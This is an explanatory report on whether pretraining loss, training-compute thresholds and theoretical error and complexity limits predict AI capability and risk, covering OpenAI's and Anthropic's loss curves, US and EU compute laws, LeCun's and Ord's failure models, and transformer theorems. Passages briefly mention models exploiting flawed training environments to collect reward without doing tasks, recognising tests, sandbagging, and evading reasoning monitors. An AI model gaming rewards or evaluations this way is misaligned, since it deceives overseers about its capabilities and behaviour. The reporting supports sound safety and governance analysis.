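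People are far worse than an ideal judge at telling a model from a human. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute text conversations with a human and a model at once, and took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Barnett and Besiroglu account for this with a factor for how much more text a person needs than an ideal judge, but that factor is hard to measure.

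They presented their result as an upper bound on the compute needed, which is sensible. A model might do excellent science even if a quirk of style made it easy to recognise. It might also learn to do science from rewards, without imitating anyone. Models have since learned more or less this way, so the bound can be correct and still be much too high to be useful.

The entropy is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody knows the entropy of human text, so the direct approach takes the floor from a fitted curve, and small errors there have large effects. Suppose a model's loss is 1.70:

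| Assumed floor | Excess loss | Tokens for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.10 | 23 |
| 1.65 | 0.05 | 46 |
| 1.69 | 0.01 | 230 |
| 1.699 | 0.001 | 2,300 |

Lowering the floor by 2.4%, from 1.69 to 1.65, cuts the answer to a fifth of its value. The floor matters most when a model gets close to human writing, which is the case the method is meant for. The 1.69 figure also applies only to the text and tokens that DeepMind used.

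### OpenAI's loss curve

Companies almost never publish their pretraining losses, but on 22 November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's in a post on the company's website. He described pretraining as the stage that creates a model's underlying intelligence, and later stages such as reinforcement learning as drawing out particular abilities. On this view, loss measures what matters most. It also has the advantage of being a single number that OpenAI has tracked for years.

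The post on OpenAI's site gives the loss on a set of the company's own code that it kept out of training. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, each one corresponds to an average probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. (The average here is a geometric mean.)

| Model | Loss | Average probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
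| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki wrote that extrapolating from recent progress suggests further transformative abilities will appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. He did not know what they would be, and thought OpenAI might not be testing for them yet. He also stressed that it had not been at all clear beforehand that the earlier abilities would appear at the losses they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses.

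The window is therefore a theory-derived estimate that uses very little theory. It begins at a loss 0.06 below the mathematics model's, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 0.08 apart, so another important change after a step of that size is a fair guess. But the table has only two earlier steps, and Pachocki matched abilities to them afterwards. His prediction is also hard to disprove because he names no ability. The blog thezvi adds that everything about AI models has been improving at once. The mathematics model surely differed from earlier ones in its later training too, so its lower loss may not explain its new abilities.

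There is better evidence that loss is changing quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. (Cotra also wrote the biological anchors report.) The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's window would take a little over three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the recent rate.

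Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, worried that OpenAI's way of measuring might have caused the bend in the curve. OpenAI admits that the set of code is small. thezvi doubts that this explains the bend but points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for the change. If a new tokenizer makes tokens 10% longer on average, a model that predicts the text exactly as well as before has a loss per token about 10% higher. Without a correction, GPT-4o and later models would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were. Progress before 2026 could therefore have been faster than the figures suggest, but the tokenizer change came too early to explain the bend.

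Pachocki proposes that companies agree on a first limit, based on loss "and other measurements", and commit not to cross it until they have reached a concrete safety milestone. His example was a successor to the monitors that currently read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies would then set the next limit. As PYMNTS notes, he did not suggest a value or a date for the first limit.

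### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it. He led the 2020 work on scaling laws, so he is unlikely to be prejudiced against the measure.

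He began with OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, both give the comparison between OpenAI's losses and the models' scores on Anthropic's capabilities index (AECI):

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
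| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Large-scale reinforcement learning raised the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 by 15 to 22 points while barely changing their loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

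The index also has weaknesses. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method, which estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders cannot check the scores. Small gaps may also be noise. In Epoch AI's public index, the uncertainty range for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is about seven points wide, so the three-point gap between two versions of Sonnet means little. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is much wider than that range. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds, from public scores, that capabilities began to grow faster around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

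The table also gives Pachocki some support. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lacked the long reasoning training that o1 and o3 received, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. Loss ranked the models correctly where their later training was similar. Pachocki had himself listed the weakness of loss as a measure, writing that step-by-step reasoning leaves the loss unchanged but greatly increases what a model can do.

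The two men disagree mainly about how far reinforcement learning can take a model whose loss has stopped falling. If a model's loss limits how capable later training can make it, then capping loss would eventually cap ability. If it doesn't, a company could keep making its models more dangerous for years without going below the permitted loss. Giving the same reinforcement learning to pretrained models with a range of losses and comparing the results would help settle this, but neither man has published such an experiment.

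Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, explains that a developer could change its training to make the loss worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. For example, since OpenAI's test consists of code, a company might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it afterwards. Companies have no reason to do this today, because they use loss to guide their own research and want it to be accurate, but a limit would give them one. How well loss tracked ability before a limit is therefore only weak evidence of how well it would do so afterwards.

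Kaplan's third objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will probably train smaller models and put more work into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Models practise in artificial environments, and if one is faulty, a model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

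Kaplan also cites Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better and scores fall as the pretrained model gets larger. IT之家 lists 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This fits his argument, but the evidence is thin because there are only four models, and they surely differ in more than size. Kaplan also warns that models have become better at noticing when someone is testing them, which could improve the scores without improving the behaviour.

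He wants companies to track a capabilities index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than rely on a single limit on loss. He would put outside auditors inside the companies to verify the figures. All of these measures depend on testing finished models, so sandbagging and the evaluation gap are problems here too.

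### The case for tracking loss anyway

Benchmarks stop being useful as models improve. Pachocki points out that the tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4, because models got nearly everything right, and that modern tests would have been meaningless for GPT-2. Loss has stayed informative throughout, and a developer can measure it during pretraining, before training the model to act as an assistant. A model at that stage only predicts text, so it has much less opportunity to hide its abilities than a finished model that may recognise a test.

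Loss also reflects improvements in methods, which a count of FLOP does not. This matters more now that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, as Kaplan disclosed. A METR researcher who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, doubted that loss was exactly the right measure for limits but thought it much better than compute alone. Cotra called loss a natural measure to track and to base limits on.

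Kaplan's lower bound suggests how prediction loss could be used. If a model's loss has fallen past an agreed value, the model is probably capable enough to need extra safeguards. If it has not, the company still has to test the finished model, because reinforcement learning may have made it that capable anyway. Using loss to trigger scrutiny doesn't require an upper bound on ability, but using it as permission to go ahead does.

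Even a trigger is hard to place because nobody knows the floor. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, and the formula from the direct approach shows how much depends on where it is. Suppose a model's loss on OpenAI's code falls from 0.76 to 0.69. If the floor is 0.50, the text an ideal judge needs to reach odds of 10 to 1 grows modestly, from about 9 tokens to 12. If the floor is 0.65, it nearly triples, from about 21 tokens to 58.

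Companies would also need a common scale. Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different text in different units, so, as Faisal reports, only the shapes of their curves are comparable. One solution is for a company to let others use its test set, as OpenAI did with Microsoft. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, so this loss is directly comparable with OpenAI's, and it is close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

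Suleyman called this a special case. For other companies he suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides the loss by the average length of a token to remove most of the effect of the tokenizer. With tokens averaging four bytes, a loss of 0.9 per token is 0.9 ÷ (4 × ln 2), or about 0.32 bits per byte. The companies would still have to agree on a test text. A company whose training data resembled that text would get a lower loss than an equally capable rival, and a company that had seen the text in advance could train on it. Pachocki gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose scores on code are a poor guide to their general abilities because of the text they were trained on.

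## Do limits on training compute mark where danger begins?

Lawmakers seeking to limit advanced AI chose training compute rather than prediction loss. A developer can work out the compute before training starts, and companies don't have to agree on a test text first. The two figures now in law, 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, reflect judgements about which models were the most advanced at the time, not calculations of how much harm a model trained with that much compute could do.

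### Where the numbers came from

The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more compute than that. No known model had reached it at the time. The order gave no reasoning for the figure, which was meant as a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions.

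Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept its compute threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that California, New York and Illinois define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Trump's later order on frontier models contains no figure and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency.

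| Rule | Limit (FLOP) | Status in late 2026 | Main duties above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Rescinded | Report training plans and safety tests to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Duties apply since August 2025 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety information, report incidents |
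| New York, RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Enacted December 2025 | Similar to California's |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Signed July 2026 | Similar, plus a yearly outside audit for large developers |

The EU law targets models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and the European Commission says its compute threshold is meant "to capture the most advanced models". In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) infer that legislators probably picked a number that captured those models when the law was drafted. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, had probably used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

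Anterola and colleagues note that the California and New York laws also define a catastrophic risk, as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But the statutes contain no estimate of how much compute a model needs before it could cause such harm. The figures of 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> therefore roughly mark the frontier, which is where danger begins only if less capable models are safe and frontier models are not.

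### How the count works

For pretraining, developers can estimate the compute from the number of parameters, $N$, and the number of tokens, $D$:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, nearly four times the EU limit.

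The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. If 16,000 chips each complete 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the same run takes about 69 days. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and let the regulator use their geometric mean. A cloud company that rents out the chips could check the hardware figure without seeing the model.

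The best argument for using compute is that a limit can be applied before there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues think a developer normally knows one to three weeks before the main training run whether a model will exceed the limit.

### From compute to harm

The theory behind the limits is that more compute lowers the prediction loss, a lower loss brings new abilities, and new abilities bring risk.

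Compute predicts loss well at any given moment. Erben and colleagues reproduce an Epoch AI plot of 231 language models in which the larger runs clearly reached lower losses. The relationship shifts as methods improve, though. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed threefold a year, then after three years a developer can match the performance of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model with

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^3} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

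That is slightly more compute than GPT-3's training took in 2020. At the faster estimate of sixfold a year, it would be about 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. A model that had to be evaluated in 2023 could therefore have an equally capable successor in 2026 whose training compute is far below the limit.

The link between a model's loss and its abilities is weaker. Erben and colleagues find that compute only weakly predicts a model's average score over many tasks, and unreliably predicts its score on a single task. The single-task result matters a great deal for compute limits because the feared abilities are specific, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software.

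Training after pretraining can also add a lot of ability with little compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. Such small models still lacked the flexibility of larger ones, so a developer can't skip pretraining altogether.

Reinforcement learning has made this a problem at the frontier too. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute effectively in post-training. OpenAI then focused on that stage, and GPT-5 used less total training compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. A regulator who judged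 the two models by training compute would have rated GPT-4.5 the more dangerous.

California's statute counts compute used for reinforcement learning, and the EU's rules count compute used to improve a model before release. But a FLOP used for reinforcement learning can improve a model more than a FLOP used for pretraining, and the two count equally. Proposals to simplify the count could make this problem worse. To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues suggest letting developers omit from their detailed records any operations that together use less than 20% of the training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that made it good at reasoning. A developer that used a slightly smaller share could have left that stage out of its detailed records.

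Limits on training compute don't count the computation used to run a model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a way into a computer system on each attempt, and the attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or about 99.5%, with no further training. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller, but it can still be large. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) considers counting some of this computation as if it were training, and warns that the conversion rate between the two could vary by task.

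Risk also depends on things that no measure of the model captures. A model that anyone can download poses a different risk from the same model behind a company's monitoring, although the training compute is the same. People may also adapt, for example by using AI to fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. Erben and colleagues call the relationship between abilities and systemic risk "poorly understood". CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study for the Commission's research centre, which proposes counting a model's users as well.

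### What Anthropic disclosed

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to guess how the most capable models compare with the legal limits. In a rare exception, Kaplan wrote in a December 2026 reply to OpenAI that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and many with considerably less.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws, gave more detail the same day. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that some of the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs had advanced the frontier of AI abilities. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. The compute figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on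 the forum LessWrong that cites McCandlish.

This is the most direct test so far of 10<sup>26</sup> as a marker of danger, and the marker did badly. The laws in California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model by that number alone, so some of the most capable models of 2026 did not count. In California a large developer must publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the developer's general duties apply once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the line. A company with one such model therefore stays under the law but need not publish reports on new models below the line. McCandlish said that reliance on the limit had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share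 AI models, outside the rules.

The disclosure is limited evidence. It covers one company, which considers itself more efficient than its rivals, and "most" leaves room for exceptions, which may be the models that matter most. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN's post, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it today would still take 10<sup>26</sup>. Both inputs are Nesov's estimates, but if they are right, the limit could still catch the strongest model of each generation.

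backslashN was more worried about international agreements. Some proposals for slowing AI development rely on inspectors who monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If a developer needs less compute than the planners assumed, more clusters are large enough, and a secret project is easier to hide. Publishing better algorithms, which one such plan would have companies do, would make this worse.

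### A filter for closer scrutiny

Two 2024 papers took opposite sides on compute limits. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defended them as an initial filter. (Heim also co-wrote the European study with the same main title.) Heim and Koessler argued that compute is easy to measure, known in advance, hard to fake and closely tied to cost, so a limit mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. They thought a regulator would have to test a model to decide which safeguards it needs, rather than rely on compute.

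Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, replied in effect that compute is too poor a guide even for sorting models by risk. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* points to small models that outperform much larger ones, and argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Because nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which scale, Hooker argued, a fixed limit was likely to miss the dangerous models. Hooker preferred limits that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

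Later evidence favours Hooker on prediction, since GPT-5 and the smaller Claude models are the kind of case Hooker described. But Heim and Koessler were defending a more modest use of compute thresholds, as a filter, and a filter can tolerate many errors if something else catches them. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The American state laws rely much more on their compute threshold, because they impose no requirements on a developer that has never trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, however capable its models are.

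Experts also disagree about whether the limits should be higher or lower. In 2025 Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU limit from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> because it caught too many models, some of them a generation old and probably harmless. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice had assumed, as *AI Act Documents* records, that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, and warned that 10<sup>25</sup> might soon stop serving its purpose. But Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the American limit to 10<sup>25</sup>. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the proposal more credible than if it mainly burdened competitors.

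The two recommendations conflict because a limit has to rise to follow the frontier but fall to follow a fixed level of ability. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping the limit one order of magnitude below the largest known run, and the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Starting from 10<sup>25</sup>, a limit that rises fourfold a year reaches 6.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> after three years, while the compute needed for the original ability falls to 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, about 1,700 times lower than the limit. A single limit cannot serve both purposes, so a regulator has to choose one.

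Lowering the limit as an ability takes less compute to reach soon becomes impractical. A limit of 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> would cover many models, including old ones that used their compute inefficiently and can do very little. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. Once an ability has spread to home computers, a limit on training compute can do little about it.

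Following the frontier is more realistic, because it gives regulators early notice. The first company to reach an ability usually spends more than those that copy it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. If regulators examine the first model closely, they have some months to prepare for the rest.

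For that purpose 10<sup>26</sup> was probably too high in 2026. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed it, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues made their recommendation before anyone outside Anthropic knew how little compute its models used, and they admitted that they would probably have advised something different a year earlier. A limit that is too low leads to some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but with one that is too high, nobody outside the company has to examine a dangerous model. This favours a limit well below the largest runs, as long as the regulator has enough staff to examine the models it covers.

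Other criteria can limit how many developers a rule covers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework from Anthropic that would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue passed $500 million or its annual AI research budget passed $1 billion. This would spare universities and small firms that pass the 10<sup>25</sup> compute threshold, but it would also miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run. California's government moved in the same direction in November 2026, when it recommended that licensed outside organisations test large developers' models continuously. The legislature would have to approve this first, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency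 shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

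## Have theoretical limits on language models held in practice?

Training compute thresholds are guesses about where models become dangerous. Other theory-derived estimates set limits on capability that models supposedly cannot exceed. If a limit is too low, people won't prepare for the abilities it rules out. Several of these limits are now old enough to compare with what models have since done.

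### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known argument of this kind. Language models write one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposed that every token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

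$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 4 times in 100,000. LeCun concluded that such models were "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

The argument's algebra is correct, so the dispute is about its assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a page on Stanford's computer science site, lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and a model can never recover from an error. LeCun stated the independence assumption on a slide for a seminar at New York University, according to PPC Land.

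Whether token errors are independent matters a great deal. If a model gets 1% of its tokens fatally wrong, but all of those tokens are in one answer out of every hundred, the other 99 answers are correct, however long they are. Real errors do cluster, because a model that misunderstands a question tends to get most of the answer wrong.

The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. Suppose that a model that has gone wrong has a probability $r$ of getting back on track at each later token. In a long answer, the chance of being on track at the end settles at

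$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

With $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 10%, this is 91%, whether the output is a thousand tokens or a million. A model can't undo some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, but it can find and fix a bug in its own program. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), includes a review of 63 transcripts of AI agents at work. In these, newer models were markedly better at adapting to their mistakes, while older ones often repeated an action that didn't work.

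Even if all three assumptions were true, the formula would set a ceiling only if $e$ could not fall. To succeed half the time at a task requiring 100,000 tokens, a model would need an $e$ of about 7 in a million, and LeCun's slide gives no reason why a model couldn't achieve that.

The models have since exceeded any limit that a 1% error rate would imply. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete only tasks that take a person about two seconds. In May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. These models still write one token at a time, the feature LeCun blamed, although the training that taught them to check their own work could be considered a redesign, which would make his conclusion partly right.

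### The half-life of an agent

Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to whole tasks, using measured data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need to do the task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance. If $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length $t$, and the longest task it completes with probability $p$, are:

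$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h} \qquad\qquad T_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

For $p$ = 80%, the fraction is 0.322, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of only 52 seconds. Under this model, an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do two days' work, because a 50% chance of completing one day's work implies a 25% chance of completing two.

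Ord found that this curve, with one adjustable value, fitted METR's data about as well as the two-value curve METR used, though he did not test the fit formally. The table compares his formula with measured horizons for three models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post quoting METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
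|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

The predictions are much closer than the 1% formula's would be, but they are all too high, by a growing margin. Kwa and colleagues had already noted that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas Ord's formula implies about three times.

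In January 2026 Hamilton (2026), a blogger who had reanalysed METR's data, let the failure rate change as a task goes on by adding an exponent $\kappa$:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. If $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If it is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task continues. Hamilton got a value below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Two weeks later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord wrote that he had probably been wrong. With a 50% horizon of one hour, lowering $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.6 cuts the 80% horizon from 19 minutes to 9 but raises the chance of completing a four-hour task from 6% to 20%.

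In November 2026, Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proved that METR's curves cannot show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, so they do not establish that the simple model of a constant failure rate needed correcting. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. In the first 15 minutes, it fails about 27% of the tasks. After two hours it has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so it fails only about 4.5% of the remaining tasks in the next 15 minutes. The overall failure rate falls sixfold, although the rate on each task never changes. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

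Running the same task several times helps to separate the two explanations. METR's agents normally attempt each task six times. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task near its horizon, it would succeed on all six attempts for about one task in 64. But on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the apparent luck therefore comes from differences between tasks that human working time doesn't capture.

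Zhao used this information to estimate how the failure rate changes during a task. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise. In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had timed people doing the tasks or only estimated how long they would take. The estimates did not clearly show a falling rate for any model. These estimates assume that a three-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that goes on for longer, but METR has never observed the same task at several lengths.

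The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

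Ord's formula is still a useful approximation for 80% success, provided users know that it probably overestimates the time horizon by up to a factor of two. It shouldn't be extended to 99% success, because Hamilton's curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than METR's.

The figures also do not carry over to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that AI reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment for flawed tasks, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. The gap is partly because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and an expert who already knows the code might finish in a tenth of the time. The kind of task also explains some of the gap. According to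 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work in November 2026, and AI models designed evaluations for its staff, who considered none of them useful.

### What theorems about transformers rule out

LeCun and Ord both made assumptions about how errors behave. Mathematicians have also proved limits on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, and these results certainly follow from their premises.

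A standard test case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. This is easy for a person, but Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that it is hard for a transformer that has to answer immediately. A transformer combines information by attention, which takes a weighted average over the input. If the weights cannot become extremely unequal, each symbol in a string of length $n$ gets a weight of roughly $1/n$. A fixed number of layers can't magnify that weight much, so the effect of changing one symbol on the output shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. But changing one symbol always changes the parity, so the network's outputs for odd and even strings get closer together, and its confidence in either answer approaches 50%.

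In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer that computes parity perfectly at any length. For a string of $n$ symbols containing $k$ 1s, the network uses averaging to find the fraction $k/n$. It compares this with each symbol's position divided by $n$ to find position $k$, then checks whether that position is odd or even. The difference between its outputs for "odd" and "even" shrinks as strings get longer, as Hahn had proved, but it always has the right sign. Chiang and Cholak then used layer normalization, a standard component that rescales the numbers inside the network, to magnify this difference so that the network gives the correct answer a high probability.

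Hahn's theorem is true, but transformers can compute parity, contrary to the theorem's natural reading. Chiang and Cholak showed this by constructing a transformer whose values they chose by hand, so their result leaves open whether ordinary training would ever find such a transformer.

A model can compute parity more easily if it writes out its reasoning. For the string 1011, it writes whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even after each symbol: odd, odd, even, odd. Each step needs only the previous answer and the next symbol. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed how much this helps in general. Without intermediate steps, a transformer can perform only computations that a circuit with a fixed number of layers could do, however long the input is. If the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input, it can solve parity and every other problem that needs only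 a fixed amount of memory. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve under the same kind of limit.

Parts of the earlier limits have held, however. Also in 2023, Guhao Feng and colleagues proved, assuming a widely believed conjecture, that a transformer of fixed depth cannot directly give the value of long arithmetic expressions unless its size grows enormously with the expressions' length. They then trained transformers on such problems. Those that had to answer immediately failed, while those that learned to write out the steps succeeded. The results agreed with the theorem, and the experiment tested the same kind of network under the same restriction.

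The theorem covers a single pass through the network, so it does not apply to a deployed assistant, which makes thousands of passes, reads its own notes and can write a short program to do the counting. A proof that one pass cannot do something is still useful to an evaluator, because it identifies problems on which the model has to reason in writing, where a monitor can read it.

Theorems about hard problems can be misread in a similar way. For example, nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest route through a long list of cities quickly. Yet the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a route through about 1.9 million of the world's towns and cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. The hard part is guaranteeing the best possible answer every time, which neither a delivery company nor someone planning an attack needs. A proof that a problem is hard therefore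 gives little reassurance about an AI when a good answer is enough.

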